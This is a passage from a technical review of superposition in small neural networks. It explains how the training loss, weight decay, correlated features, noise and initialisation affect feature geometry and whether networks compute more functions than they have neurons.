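Linda's networks did find superposition with three features. With four or five, they represented two features at roughly right angles and dropped the rest. Her explanation is that positive interference is especially costly under this loss. (She also writes that she was surprised not to see more superposition with three features, which contradicts her description of that case and may be a slip for four.)

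A more specific explanation is that the readouts have no bias, so each one changes sign along a line through the origin. To get all the signs right, every feature needs a line with its own direction on one side and all the other features' directions on the opposite side. This is impossible for more than three features in a plane, because removing any one direction would have to leave a gap of more than 180 degrees between its neighbours. With n features, these n gaps add up to 720 degrees, since they count every angle around the circle twice, so n must be less than four.

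Spreading features evenly is a poor choice when some outputs must have the wrong sign or stay at zero. If four features form two opposite pairs, the loss summed over features can't fall below 1.39 per input. If instead two features have long vectors at right angles and the other two share a very short vector, the loss can approach 0.69 as the weights grow at suitable rates. On a plot, this would look much like Linda's result, with two features present and the others missing.

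With a bias, the line where a readout changes sign no longer has to pass through the origin, so it can separate any corner of a regular polygon from all the others. A third neuron that supplies a constant would have the same effect. The tendency to keep two features may therefore come more from the network having two neurons and no bias than from binary cross-entropy itself.

Classifiers with a bias and enough dimensions behave differently. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) proves that binary cross-entropy leads to a simplex if m is at least n − 1, and that the best bias can separate the scores of correct classes from those of incorrect ones. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) extends this to classes of unequal frequency, for a loss that averages within each class before averaging across classes so that rare classes don't count less.

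### Softmax cross-entropy and neural collapse

Linda judged that softmax cross-entropy did best at producing superposition in her experiments, apart from its restriction to one active feature.

Most of the theory about cross-entropy loss comes from research on classifiers, where each class plays the role of a feature and exactly one class is active for each example. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described what happens in a classifier's last hidden layer late in training, and named it neural collapse. The hidden vectors of all examples in a class converge to a single point. These points become equally far apart, and each class's readout weights line up with its point.

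Theorists usually study neural collapse by assuming that the earlier layers can map each example to any vector in the last hidden layer. With one example per class, this model is equivalent to the linear autoencoder with one active feature, whose encoder can also map each input to any vector.

If m is at least n − 1, the class directions can form a simplex. The squared length of the sum of n unit vectors is n plus twice the sum of their pairwise inner products. This can't be negative, so the average inner product is at least −1/(n − 1). In a simplex, every pair has exactly this inner product, so every incorrect output is equally far below the correct one. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and m at least n, every global minimum of softmax cross-entropy has this form.

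In a classifier trained with softmax cross-entropy, the class directions overlap even when the layer has enough dimensions to make them perpendicular. Squared error penalises a negative output for an inactive class, but cross-entropy rewards it, because lowering an incorrect output increases the lead of the correct one.

### More classes than dimensions

When n exceeds m + 1, a simplex no longer fits. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) worked out what replaces it if all hidden vectors and readout weights have length 1. They divided the outputs by a temperature τ before the softmax. As τ approaches zero, the loss depends mainly on the example whose correct class has the smallest lead.

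The best readout weights then form what they call a softmax code. For each direction, take the shortest distance to the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A softmax code makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Some cases have simple solutions:

| Classes and dimensions | Best arrangement | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| n at most m + 1 | Simplex | n/(n − 1) |
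| n from m + 2 to 2m | Opposite pairs on perpendicular axes, or part of such a set | 1 |
| Any n above 2, m = 2 | Evenly spaced around a circle | 1 − cos(360°/n) |

In a plane the distance is 1.5 for three classes, 1 for four, 0.69 for five and 0.38 for seven. The classes get closer together as their number grows, but the loss doesn't require the network to drop any of them. Higher dimensions have much more room. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the width required for a fixed separation grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

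Four classes in a plane form two opposite pairs under softmax cross-entropy, which separates points, while L4 loss separates lines and favours placing them 45 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues conclude from similar contrasts that researchers should interpret an observed arrangement together with the training objective and the distribution of the features.

Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on a ResNet18, a standard image network, that distinguished 100 classes using ten dimensions. At low temperatures, the hidden vectors and readout weights approached the predicted arrangement. Good accuracy on new images also required a low temperature.

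The loss determines the shape but not which class goes where. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network with two dimensions on images of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. There are three ways to place four classes in opposite pairs. In all five runs, the network placed cats next to dogs. Fixing the directions in advance with cats opposite dogs gave an accuracy of 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two placements.

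The limit on length matters for these results because, without it, a network can bring the loss close to zero by increasing its weights, for any arrangement in which every direction is separable from the rest. Weight decay also limits length, but Jiang and colleagues found that it did not produce equally long and evenly spaced vectors when there were many classes.

Overlapping class directions also affect how easily a small change to the input can alter the predicted class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained classifiers with softmax cross-entropy to pick the class with the largest total input. In one example, seven classes shared two dimensions. The paper compares actual attacks on these networks with the best attacks the geometry allows.

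### Neural collapse under squared error

Classifiers trained on squared error can also form a simplex, but the theorems showing this include weight decay and usually a bias. They therefore need not conflict with the finding that squared error does not favor one code over another.

With three classes in two dimensions and a bias, the triangle (a simplex) and the one-feature-per-neuron code both have zero error, so squared error alone doesn't favor either. Adding weight decay favors the triangle because it can reach zero error with smaller weights. The smallest possible sum of squared encoder and readout weights is 4 for the triangle and about 5.66 for the one-feature-per-neuron code.

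Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, give the full solution for balanced classes. Provided weight decay isn't strong enough to shrink everything to zero, the result depends on the width:

1. If m = n − 1, the class averages form a simplex.
2. If m is at least n, the result depends on the bias. With little or no penalty on the bias, they form a simplex. With no bias they are perpendicular. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) proves these two cases separately and points out that a penalised bias may produce neither arrangement.
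3. If m is less than n − 1, their inner products form the best rank-m approximation to those of a simplex. In general, the averages are then neither equally long nor as far apart as possible.

The last case agrees with the linear analysis. The matrix of inner products for a simplex has n − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so it has many best rank-m approximations. For four classes in a plane, one solution is two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors, and another is a triangle for three of the classes with the fourth at the origin. Both have the same squared error and the same weight penalty, although the second effectively drops a class.

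Zhou and colleagues saw the practical effect of this in a ResNet18 trained on ten classes. Under squared error, the network needed at least nine dimensions to fit the training images well. With fewer, more images fell on the boundary between classes. Networks trained with softmax cross-entropy performed about equally well at every width.

They also compared how the two losses change as a hidden vector moves when the readout is already a simplex. Squared error changes steeply with the vector's length and only slowly with its angle, although the angle determines the predicted class. Over a large region, cross-entropy responds more to the angle. This may explain why squared error often needs rescaling when there are many classes.

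### Giving active features more weight

One form of rescaling multiplies the squared error on the correct class by a factor above 1. In feature terms, errors on inactive features then count less than errors on the active one. Let c be the weight of an inactive feature's error when the active feature's error has weight 1. For one active feature and no bias, minimising over the readout gives a lowest total error of

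$$\sum_i \frac{c(1-h_i)}{c+(1-c)h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the leverage of feature i, its share of the layer's dimensions. At c = 1 this is the usual squared error, n − m, however the network divides its dimensions. For c below 1, each extra bit of leverage helps a feature less than the last, so the total is lowest when all features have equal shares. For c above 1, extra leverage helps more and more, and it is best to drop n − m features.

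For three features in two neurons and c = 0.1, the loss per input is 0.333 for the one-feature-per-neuron code, 0.061 for the shared-neuron code and 0.048 for the triangle. But this weighting doesn't spread features out the way L4 loss does, because a shared-neuron code also gives every feature equal leverage when n is a multiple of m, so it ties with the best distributed code.

At c = 0, the loss includes only the outputs for active features. The network can then bring the loss to zero by giving all n features the same vector. Every output is 1 whichever feature is active, which is correct for the active feature, and the errors on the inactive features don't add to the loss.

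The main objection to a loss that ignores false activations is that it doesn't test whether later layers can tell when a feature is present, and storing a feature is useful only if they can. One possible defence is that a real network might have some other way of selecting the relevant output. A comparison with softmax cross-entropy doesn't justify the loss, because cross-entropy does penalise false activations. It scores only the probability of the correct class, but that probability depends on all the outputs.

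An active-features-only loss is harder to minimise if other features are weakly active at the same time, because their cross-talk disturbs the estimate that the loss scores. The effect is like that of a small positive c. For example, background features one tenth as large as the main one contribute about one hundredth as much squared cross-talk. Such a loss favours representing every feature, but it still puts much less pressure on the network to keep features distinguishable than ordinary reconstruction loss does.

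### Replacing reconstruction with a similarity task

All the losses so far train the network to identify which features are active. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, instead trained a network to pick which of two items is closer to a third. They used the 2022 tied ReLU autoencoder, without a bias, to represent 50 items in ten dimensions. The items were evenly spaced points on a circle or a line segment.

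On each training example, the network received two reference items, i and j, and a probe, k. Its similarity score for two items was the inner product of their vectors, with negative values replaced by zero. The probability of choosing item i was

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_k\rangle)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_k\rangle)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j,w_k\rangle)}.$$

The loss rewarded a high probability for the reference item closer to the probe. Only the ratio of the two scores mattered, so the loss did not penalise overlap itself.

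The same network, trained for comparison to reconstruct single active items under squared error, made the vectors as close to perpendicular as ten dimensions allowed. Each item had a high similarity with itself and small, irregular similarities with the rest. The network became better at identifying items but no better at determining which were close together.

In the network trained on similarity, items close together on the circle had strongly overlapping vectors, and the overlap fell roughly linearly with distance. Beyond a certain distance the inner products became negative, so the ReLU set the similarity to zero. The researchers had started this network with positive weights so that all the vectors overlapped at first, because random directions would already have been nearly perpendicular.

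Nurisso and colleagues also derived how the range of similarity affects the two abilities. Suppose an item counts as similar to a fraction b of all items and completely dissimilar to the rest, on a uniform space such as the circle. With two reference items, the probabilities of a correct similarity judgment and a correct identification are

$$p_S = \tfrac12 + b - b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac b2 .$$

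When b is close to zero, identification is nearly perfect and similarity judgments are guesses. Similarity judgments are best at b = 1/2, where both probabilities are 3/4. In the trained networks, similarity declined gradually, and a version of the formulas that assumes linear decline matched the networks well.

Early in training, identification and similarity judgments both improved. Later the range of similarity shrank, so identification kept improving while similarity judgments got worse. This is surprising because the loss directly rewards similarity judgments. On the line segment, similarity performance was lower overall because points near the ends have fewer neighbours.

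## How do correlated data, weight decay, noise and initialisation alter the geometry?

Most of the experiments so far used artificial features that were independent or active one at a time. Words in real text are correlated. For example, "Christmas" appears near "December" far more often than it would by chance. When features are correlated, squared error can favour overlapping directions even in a linear network. Weight decay, noise and the random starting weights can also change how the directions are arranged while the loss stays the same.

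### Features that help reconstruct each other

A linear network with one hidden dimension and an output bias can represent two features with variance 1 and positive correlation ρ by storing only feature 1 or by giving both features the same direction. If it stores only feature 1, it can still predict feature 2 from it, and the lowest total squared error is 1 − ρ². If the features share a direction, the neuron stores their sum and the error is 1 − ρ. The two errors are equal at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.8 sharing leaves an error of 0.2 and storing only feature 1 leaves 0.36. If the correlation is negative, opposite directions work as well as a shared direction does for a positive correlation of the same size.

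In the shared code, each feature's estimate is half its own value plus half the other feature's value. When the two values agree, the interference supplies exactly the half that is missing. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and derive a general version. If the features vary only within m dimensions, the best linear autoencoder with a tied readout reconstructs them exactly, so

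$$\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j=(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i .$$

The left-hand side is the interference on feature i, which here is proportional to the feature itself. Real data satisfy this only approximately, and the variance outside the m dimensions remains as error.

A decoder may be unable to tell features apart even when their recovery scores are good. With ρ = 0.8, each feature in the shared code scores 0.9, but if the features are binary and only one is on, a decoder can't tell which one from the neuron's value.

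To find out when a ReLU network relies on constructive interference, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve on/off features that behave like months of the year. For each sample, they drew a random position on a circle and made the months near it more likely to be on. They trained tied autoencoders, with and without a ReLU on the output, using two to twelve dimensions.

The linear network kept the leading principal components at every width, so its feature directions followed the circle until there was room for all twelve features. The ReLU network did the same below six dimensions, but from six to ten it placed features in opposite pairs. The change probably happened at six because twelve features in opposite pairs need at least six dimensions. At twelve dimensions each feature had its own dimension, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

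### Clusters and circles in word data

Prieto and colleagues then recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.8 million passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This gave them known features with natural correlations. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder of 2022, with squared error, to compress and rebuild these word lists.

With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The data contain the same circle, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

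The word "Christmas" illustrates how interference can help. When it was the only word in the input, the network's estimate was 0.2, but the correct value was 1. Related words such as "December" raised the estimate, and interference improved it in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel around the circle. When related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU remove the false reading. However, the network may miss "Christmas" in an unusual context.

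Different words in one network can rely on different mechanisms. Prieto and colleagues tested a network with 800 dimensions and counted a word as recovered if its score reached 0.5. The 522 most frequent words reached this threshold with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 reached it only with a nonlinear one. The remaining words, more than half of the total, presumably failed with both. Words with scores below 0.3 still formed clusters with related words, so a clear cluster doesn't show that the network can recover the individual words in it.

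Other researchers had already found circles of months and clusters of related features in language models. Prieto and colleagues show that word statistics can produce similar shapes in a small autoencoder, but the comparison is indirect because they did not measure the geometry of existing language models. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to list all the words that had appeared so far in a text. It too developed clusters and a circle of months, and its loss was binary cross-entropy, so these shapes do not depend on squared error.

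A circle can also appear without correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that the total returns to 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers were correlated, but their vectors still contained circles. The network had learned to represent the sine and cosine of angles assigned to each number, which it could use for the addition. Keeping only the directions that represented these values left the network's accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. Researchers therefore need to check that neighbours on a circle occur together in the data before they attribute the circle to correlated features.

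### What weight decay penalises

Weight decay penalises the total squared length of the feature directions. If a ReLU network stores n independent features, each direction needs a length near 1, so the total is about n. A linear projection onto m dimensions needs a total of only m, because $W^\top W$ then has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and their sum is the total squared length. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the ReLU network and 200 for the projection. Prieto and colleagues use this difference to explain why weight decay favours shared directions for correlated words.

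Independent features share no structure that the network can exploit. The other way to reduce the total from n to m is to drop n − m features, as the one-feature-per-neuron code does. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used this effect to control how many features a network stores.

They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on 1,000 independent features, with 10 to 100 dimensions and an average of one active feature. The i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and they varied α from 0 to 2. They also varied the strength of weight decay, including negative values. In their setup, negative weight decay pulls the length of each feature direction towards 1, so the weights don't grow without limit.

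With strong positive weight decay, roughly m features had directions with lengths near 1, and the rest had lengths near 0. With weak or negative decay, nearly every feature had a direction of substantial length. This held for all the frequency distributions tested. Changing weight decay, which is separate from the reconstruction loss, was therefore enough to determine whether the network dropped features or stored them in superposition.

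### Why the loss falls as one over the width

Liu and colleagues tried to explain why a network's loss falls in a regular way as the network grows. Their explanation depends on whether the network drops features or overlaps them.

If the network drops features, the loss is approximately their total variance, which for rare features is proportional to the sum of their frequencies. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. When their exponent α is above 1 and the network keeps the m most common features, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so at α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers it by only 13%.

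If the network stores every feature, most of the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. The average squared overlap is about 1/m when many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions. A bias and a ReLU can remove part of this interference, but Liu and colleagues argue that the rest still scales as 1/m. Doubling the width m then halves the loss, and the exact feature frequencies matter much less.

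They tested this on networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. With negative decay, they fitted the loss as a power of m for three frequency distributions:

| How frequency falls with rank | Fitted exponent (1 means loss falls as 1/m) |
|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law, α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

For the last two, they left out the narrowest networks, where the curve was not yet a power law.

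When a few features are much more common than the others, the loss falls faster than 1/m, with an exponent close to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that about m²/2 common features then have small, even overlaps, while the rarer features account for most of the loss. They acknowledge that they did not solve for the best weights, so this explanation of the measurements is not a proof. For equally common features, a later calculation by Guo and colleagues also gives a loss of roughly 1/m once the network stores all of them.

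### Does superposition explain scaling in language models?

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m.

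They also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0 ,$$

where $L_0$ is a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size and can differ between model families and texts. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply a similar value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These measurements agree with the toy model, but they don't show that overlapping directions cause the loss to fall. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the first result shows only that token directions are spread fairly evenly. The second result is hard to attribute to width alone, because wider language models are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues point out that the part of the loss that depends on depth may fall at a similar rate. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, though Liu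 and colleagues consider them less relevant to language models.

Using tokens as features is another simplification, because a model may represent many concepts that don't correspond to single tokens. Language models also minimise cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss scales with squared overlaps too, but they assume that the overlaps are small and that the only errors come from representing tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the fit has not yet been established. A more direct test would be to train language models of the same depth but different widths, and encourage or prevent superposition at each width. If overlap causes the 1/m scaling, preventing superposition should change the exponent.

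### Two features on one neuron by chance

The starting weights can also put two features on one neuron when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report by the group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a tied ReLU autoencoder with no bias, m at least as large as n, and one active feature at a time. Its loss is

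$$\sum_i\Big[(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle)^2+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{m}|W_{li}|\Big].$$

The first two terms are the squared error. The third is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the activations and so encourages each feature to use few neurons. Weight decay doesn't do this, because rotating a vector doesn't change its squared length.

Giving each feature its own neuron minimises this loss. But two features can also share a neuron as an opposite pair, with weights of opposite sign. Both solutions have the same squared error and the same penalty, so the starting weights decide between them:

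1. At first, every feature has small random weights on all the neurons.
2. The squared error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Up to a constant factor, weights above $\lambda/(1-\|w_i\|^2)$ grow and smaller ones shrink.
3. As the vector's length approaches 1, this threshold rises, and eventually only the largest weight is left.
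4. Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one of them usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, both can keep it.

There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly closely. It predicts about 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest. Adding neurons is an inefficient remedy, because 256 features need more than 16,000 neurons before the expected number falls below one.

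The resulting pairs count as superposition, but the network did not need to overlap them, and doing so did not lower its loss.

A reader of the report objected that the result may depend on features never being active together, because an opposite pair cancels when both are on. The reader expected much less sharing if features were sometimes active together. One of the researchers agreed that this assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested it. The formulas suggest that a pair, once formed, could survive its features sometimes being active together, because giving one feature a small weight δ on an unused neuron improves its readout by order δ², while the penalty grows in proportion to δ. Training could still separate the features earlier, before their other weights have disappeared.

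Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can produce incidental polysemanticity too. In layers with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, one possible reason is that neurons kept well below zero block noise, so using fewer neurons lets less noise through. This may also help explain why the network in Linda's noise experiment used almost as few neurons per circuit as possible.

### Separating these effects from the loss

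All of these factors can produce arrangements that look like the result of a particular loss. An experiment that compares losses needs to control for each one:

| Factor | What it can produce under squared error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | Clusters, circles and shared directions | Shuffle each feature's values across samples |
| Weight decay | Dropped features, or shared directions for correlated ones | Train with each loss at several strengths, including zero |
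| Noise or an L1 penalty | Few neurons per feature, and pairs on one neuron | Train with each loss with and without it |
| Starting weights | Pairs on one neuron, or irregular arrangements | Use the same large set of starting weights for each loss |

Shuffling keeps each feature's frequency but removes its correlations with other features. Common features will still occur together by chance. This may matter for sparse autoencoders, because *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixed latents to co-occurrence rather than to correlation itself.

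Using the same weight decay strength for every loss isn't always a fair comparison. L4 loss penalises small errors much less than squared error does, so a weight penalty added to the loss has a larger relative effect under L4 when errors are small.

Initialisation can affect how many neurons represent a single feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared networks trained with an L1 penalty to networks trained without one, whose biases started with a negative average. The networks with negative starting biases had about as many single-feature neurons as the best penalised network, and a lower task loss. Similar arrangements can therefore come from changing the loss or from changing only the initialisation.

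A more revealing test is to start training with each loss from the arrangement that another loss favours. For example, with three features, two neurons, one active feature at a time and a linear readout, we can start from the one-feature-per-neuron code and give the dropped feature a short vector of length 0.1 with a matching readout. Summed over the three inputs, the squared error changes from 1 to 1.0001, because the new cross-talk almost cancels the improvement. The L4 loss falls from 1 to about 0.96. Gradient descent should therefore lengthen the vector under L4 loss but barely change it under squared error.

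## Does the loss decide whether a network computes in superposition?

Most of the networks discussed so far only had to reproduce the feature values they received, but layers in real networks also compute new values from their inputs. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In the small task where researchers have compared losses most directly, the loss determines whether this happens. Networks trained on squared error computed half of the functions and dropped the rest, while networks trained on higher powers of the error computed all of them approximately.

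### Why computing is harder than storing

Suppose two features share a neuron, both with weight 1, and the task is to output the ReLU of each feature. If feature 1 is 0.5 and feature 2 is −0.8, the neuron receives −0.3 and outputs 0, but the correct output for feature 1 is 0.5. In a linear layer, the neuron would keep the value −0.3, and a readout could use other neurons to subtract feature 2's contribution. The ReLU makes this impossible because it maps every negative sum to 0.

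Redundancy limits the damage from interference between features. If each feature feeds several neurons, and any two features share few of them, a second active feature interferes with only some of the first one's neurons. The readout can then use the others, provided that few features are active at once.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a construction for on/off features. Each feature feeds a small random set of neurons with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron turns on only if at least two of its features are active. Averaging over the neurons that receive both feature i and feature j gives an estimate of "i and j". Other active features add errors to this estimate, so a correction layer follows each layer of computation. In Borobia and colleagues' restatement of the theorems, which fixes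 the number of active features and leaves out logarithmic factors, the computing layer produces errors of about $1/\sqrt m$ and the correction layer tolerates errors up to about $m^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. The construction is therefore guaranteed to work as long as the number of features, n, is below about $m^{3/2}$.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derived a lower bound on network size that holds for any design by counting the possible tasks. If each of n outputs is the AND of some pair of n inputs, there are roughly $n^{2n}$ possible tasks, and each one needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold on the order of n log n bits. A network with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits on average, n can't exceed about m²/log m. In their construction, n reaches m²/log² m. This exceeds $m^{3/2}$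 because the network applies a threshold after every stage, which restores exact on/off values before errors can build up.

Both constructions use weights that people designed, so they leave open whether training would find anything similar.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that seemed to compute in superposition, to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network receives 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Each feature is assigned a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network has one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons, and a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. The target for each feature $x_i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The residual connection supplies $x_i$,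 so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions.

If each neuron computes one of the 100 functions exactly and the network ignores the other 50, the mean squared error is p/12, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Divided by p, this error is 0.083. The trained network's error, also divided by p, was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 features alike, so it appeared to share neurons between features.

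In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Jai Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but not exactly. The connection therefore returns each feature together with small amounts of the others. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling these amounts, so their real target is

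$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal and entries of about 0.03 in size elsewhere.

To test this, they trained a plain layer of 50 neurons directly on y. It behaved like the original network, and a random symmetric M of similar strength gave almost the same losses. When they set M to zero, the trained networks no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. To check whether the mixing was useful only for guiding training towards a clever solution, they trained a network with mixing, removed the mixing from its targets and continued training. The loss immediately rose to at least that of the simple solution.

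The weights also followed M closely. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the subspace belonging to M's 50 largest eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from a factorisation of M, without training it. This network beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network. They did not fully work out how the trained network used the mixing.

### What squared error can reward

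Most of these results follow from a calculation. The layer's output is a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, one for each neuron, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional subspace, however the neurons compute their activations. The squared error is therefore at least the squared length of the part of the target outside this subspace. This is the same limit that principal component analysis gives for storage, applied to the targets instead of the inputs.

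Without mixing, the target values are independent of one another and equally distributed. Their mean square is p/6 − p²/16 along every direction perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and larger along the all-ones vector itself. The squared error of any network with m neurons, summed over features, is therefore at least

$$(n-m)\left(\frac p6 - \frac{p^2}{16}\right).$$

Computing m of the n functions exactly and ignoring the rest gives a loss of (n − m)p/6. No other method can reduce this loss by more than a fraction 3p/8, or 0.75% at p = 0.02. Squared error therefore barely rewards computing all 100 functions, even if the network could do it.

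Mixing changes this because the target then varies more along some directions than others. If M is symmetric, the mean square along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is about

$$\frac p3\left(\tfrac12 + \mu + \mu^2\right).$$

The best 50-dimensional subspace covers the directions where this is largest, which mostly have positive eigenvalues. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible loss is about 0.057 after dividing by p, just below the trained network's 0.06. The formula also implies that stronger mixing lowers this limit until the entries of M reach about 0.04, then raises it. The advantage of trained networks similarly rose and then fell as mixing got stronger.

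This limit applies only when the loss is computed on a linear readout of the neurons. If a nonlinearity follows the readout, the output no longer has to lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values under squared error, with a ReLU on both the hidden neurons and the outputs, and reported computation in superposition.

### Replacing the square with a fourth power

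In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, published in July 2026, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim removed the residual connection. The target became $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, and the 100 features fed directly into 50 neurons without biases. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so on average two were active at once.

With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. Lucius Bushnaq, who helped build the original model, suggested replacing the square with the fourth power. When the researchers did this, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well.

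They measured how evenly a network spreads its error across features. For each feature, they recorded the squared error on inputs where that feature is positive, then divided the standard deviation of these errors across features by their mean. The result is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have an error of 1/3, which is the error when the output is always zero. Networks trained on squared error scored 0.999, and those trained on L4 loss scored about 0.03. The other powers above 2 in their sweep (2.5, 3, 6 and 8) gave scores between 0.028 and 0.046. The scores barely changed between random starting points. As with storage, any power above 2 favours spreading the error.

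Computing half of the functions and ignoring the rest gives an L4 loss of 0.001, about 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs, as Bhagat and colleagues found some networks do, lowers this only to about 26 times. A random network's L4 loss is about 56 times that of the trained network.

By squared error, however, the L4 network is the worse of the two. Borobia and colleagues trained the same kind of network at p = 0.01 and reported squared errors for both losses. They can be compared with the calculated limits by dividing everything by p:

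| Network with 100 features and 50 neurons | Mean squared error divided by p |
|---|---|
| Half of the functions exact, the rest ignored | 0.083 |
| Limit with the original mixing, by direct calculation | 0.057 |
| Original network with mixing, trained on squared error | about 0.06 |
| Limit without mixing, by direct calculation | 0.083 |
| Without mixing, trained on squared error | 0.083 |
| Without mixing, trained on L4 loss | 0.119 |

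The network trained on squared error reached the limit almost exactly, so better training could not have lowered its loss by making it compute in superposition. The L4 network had a 43% higher squared error because it makes many small errors on inactive features. The evenness score leaves out these errors because it uses only inputs where the feature being scored is positive.

The outputs are also larger than those that would minimise squared error. When a single feature is active and positive, the L4 network returns about 81% of the correct value. In an even code with twice as many features as neurons, the linear readout with the lowest squared error would return 50%, which is the average leverage. A higher gain increases cross-talk but reduces the error on the active feature, which matters more under L4 loss.

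### How the L4 network works

The weights into the hidden layer cluster near 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights on five to seven neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this set of neurons the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords, so the features share the layer evenly. Two codewords share only about half a neuron on average.

Suppose one feature is active with value v. If v is positive, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.34v, and the others receive about −0.02v, which the ReLU turns into zero. The readout converts this pattern into a large value at the correct output and small values elsewhere. If v is negative, the codeword neurons output zero and the others output about 0.02|v|, so every output of the network stays close to zero. The network therefore computes the ReLU of a feature without reserving a neuron for it.

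The readout mostly inverts the encoder. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder weights, and replacing the trained readout with that pseudoinverse raises the L4 loss by 15%. Because codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to a scaled transpose of the encoder, so the network reads each feature mostly from the neurons that encode it.

The researchers used a swap test to check whether the codeword identifies the feature. They took the hidden activations produced by one feature and placed them on the codeword neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. For every such pair, the second feature had the largest output. Which feature has the largest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact activation values.

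### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

If this account is right, a list of codewords and a few numbers should be enough to rebuild the network. Let B be the n × m matrix whose entry is 1 where a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and 0 elsewhere. The simplified network has the weights

$$W_{\text{in}} = aB^\top + b(1-B^\top), \qquad W_{\text{out}} = c\,W_{\text{in}}^{+},$$

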